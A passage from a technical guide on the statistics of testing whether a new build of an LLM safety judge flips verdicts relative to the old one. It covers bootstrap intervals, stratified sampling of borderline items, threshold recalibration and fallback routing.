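The usual remedy is a bootstrap that draws whole sources instead of single items. The software randomly draws as many sources as the original set contains, with replacement, and calculates the shift. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 90% of the results form the interval. Kaya did this for a benchmark that rewords 120 questions in several ways.

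Repeated calls on the same item should also be resampled together. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, calling each judge several times on every item. They rewrote safety policies without changing their meaning, then subtracted the flip rate between identical calls from the flip rate after each rewrite. The difference was as high as 9.1% of verdicts. The same subtraction works when comparing two builds. If identical runs differ on 1% of items and the two builds differ on 2.8%, the excess is 1.8 percentage points.

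An operator may also want to test each category of harm separately, since shifts in different categories can cancel out. With 20 categories and a 5% significance threshold, about one will look significant by chance if there are enough test items. Kübler and colleagues allow for this by simulating coin tosses for every category and checking how often the most lopsided simulated category is at least as lopsided as the real result. With equivalence tests, by contrast, having more categories makes a good build less likely to pass in all of them.

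### Sampling more borderline items

Most flips happen near the decision boundary, so most verdicts in a random sample are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran a chat model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its sampling, and removed the questions whose result never changed. This almost halved the test but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by FP8 attention. The method could also work for reasoning judges, whose final scores are a poor guide to which verdicts are unstable.

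Removing the stable items raises the flip rate, so it no longer describes normal traffic. An operator can keep some of them and reweight the results instead. Suppose that 5% of stored items are borderline according to the old build's scores, and that 20% of these flip, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The true flip rate is then

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1.475%.

The table compares ways to choose 1,000 items. In each case, the operator measures the two flip rates separately and combines them with weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

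| Borderline / other items | Expected flips | Standard error of the flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 950 (as in normal traffic) | 15 | 0.36 points |
| 250 / 750 | 54 | 0.28 points |
| 500 / 500 | 102 | 0.31 points |
| 900 / 100 | 180 | 0.67 points |

Adding some extra borderline items improves the estimate, but adding too many makes it worse. In the last row, each ordinary item represents 9.5 times as much traffic as it would in a random sample, so one unexpected flip among these items has a large effect on the estimate. The operator should choose the items using only the old build's scores and calculate the shift with the same weights. The simple McNemar test is no longer valid for the combined sample, but a bootstrap that resamples within each group is.

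Kaya's human labels show how heavy weights can make an estimate imprecise. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had labelled differently, 25 of the 68 pairs in which it had called both replies harmful, and 25 of the 393 in which it had called both harmless. In the first group, the harmful reply came from the 4-bit model 34 times and from the original 9 times, a gap that accounts for only 4.4 of the estimated 19.4 points. The other 15 points came from the 50 sampled pairs. Each sampled pair from the largest group counted about 16 times, so a handful of labels largely determined the estimate, and the interval was very wide.

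### When a swap fails

A swap can fail because the test shows too large a shift or because the interval is too wide to rule out such a shift. More items are likely to help only in the second case. The operator should set the maximum number of items in advance, since adding items until the test passes makes a false pass more likely. Singh also suggests accepting a wider margin and reporting it, or reporting the shift and its interval without claiming equivalence.

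If the new build's scores have shifted but still rank items well, a new threshold may solve the problem, but it can't repair a build that ranks items differently. The operator should choose the threshold on one set of labelled items and repeat the equivalence test on another. Adjusting the threshold until the shift disappears on the test items would guarantee a pass, even if the threshold worked badly on other items.

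For an evaluation, if the old replies were stored, the operator can instead relabel them with the new build, so that one build has judged every model. This changes the published scores, so the operator should report both the old and new scores. If there are too many replies to relabel, the operator can relabel a random sample from each model and use it to estimate a correction for that model's scores. Using one correction for all the models would be risky, because a model that writes more borderline replies will usually have more verdicts that flip.

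Keeping the old build is the safest choice when past and future results must match exactly, provided the operator has the weight file and can still run the old software. A compromise is to run the cheaper new build on everything and send borderline items to the old one. In the sampling example, the borderline 5% of items account for about two-thirds of the flips, so sending them to the old build would prevent most flips. The operator would have to identify those items from the new build's scores and test the combined system as a separate build.
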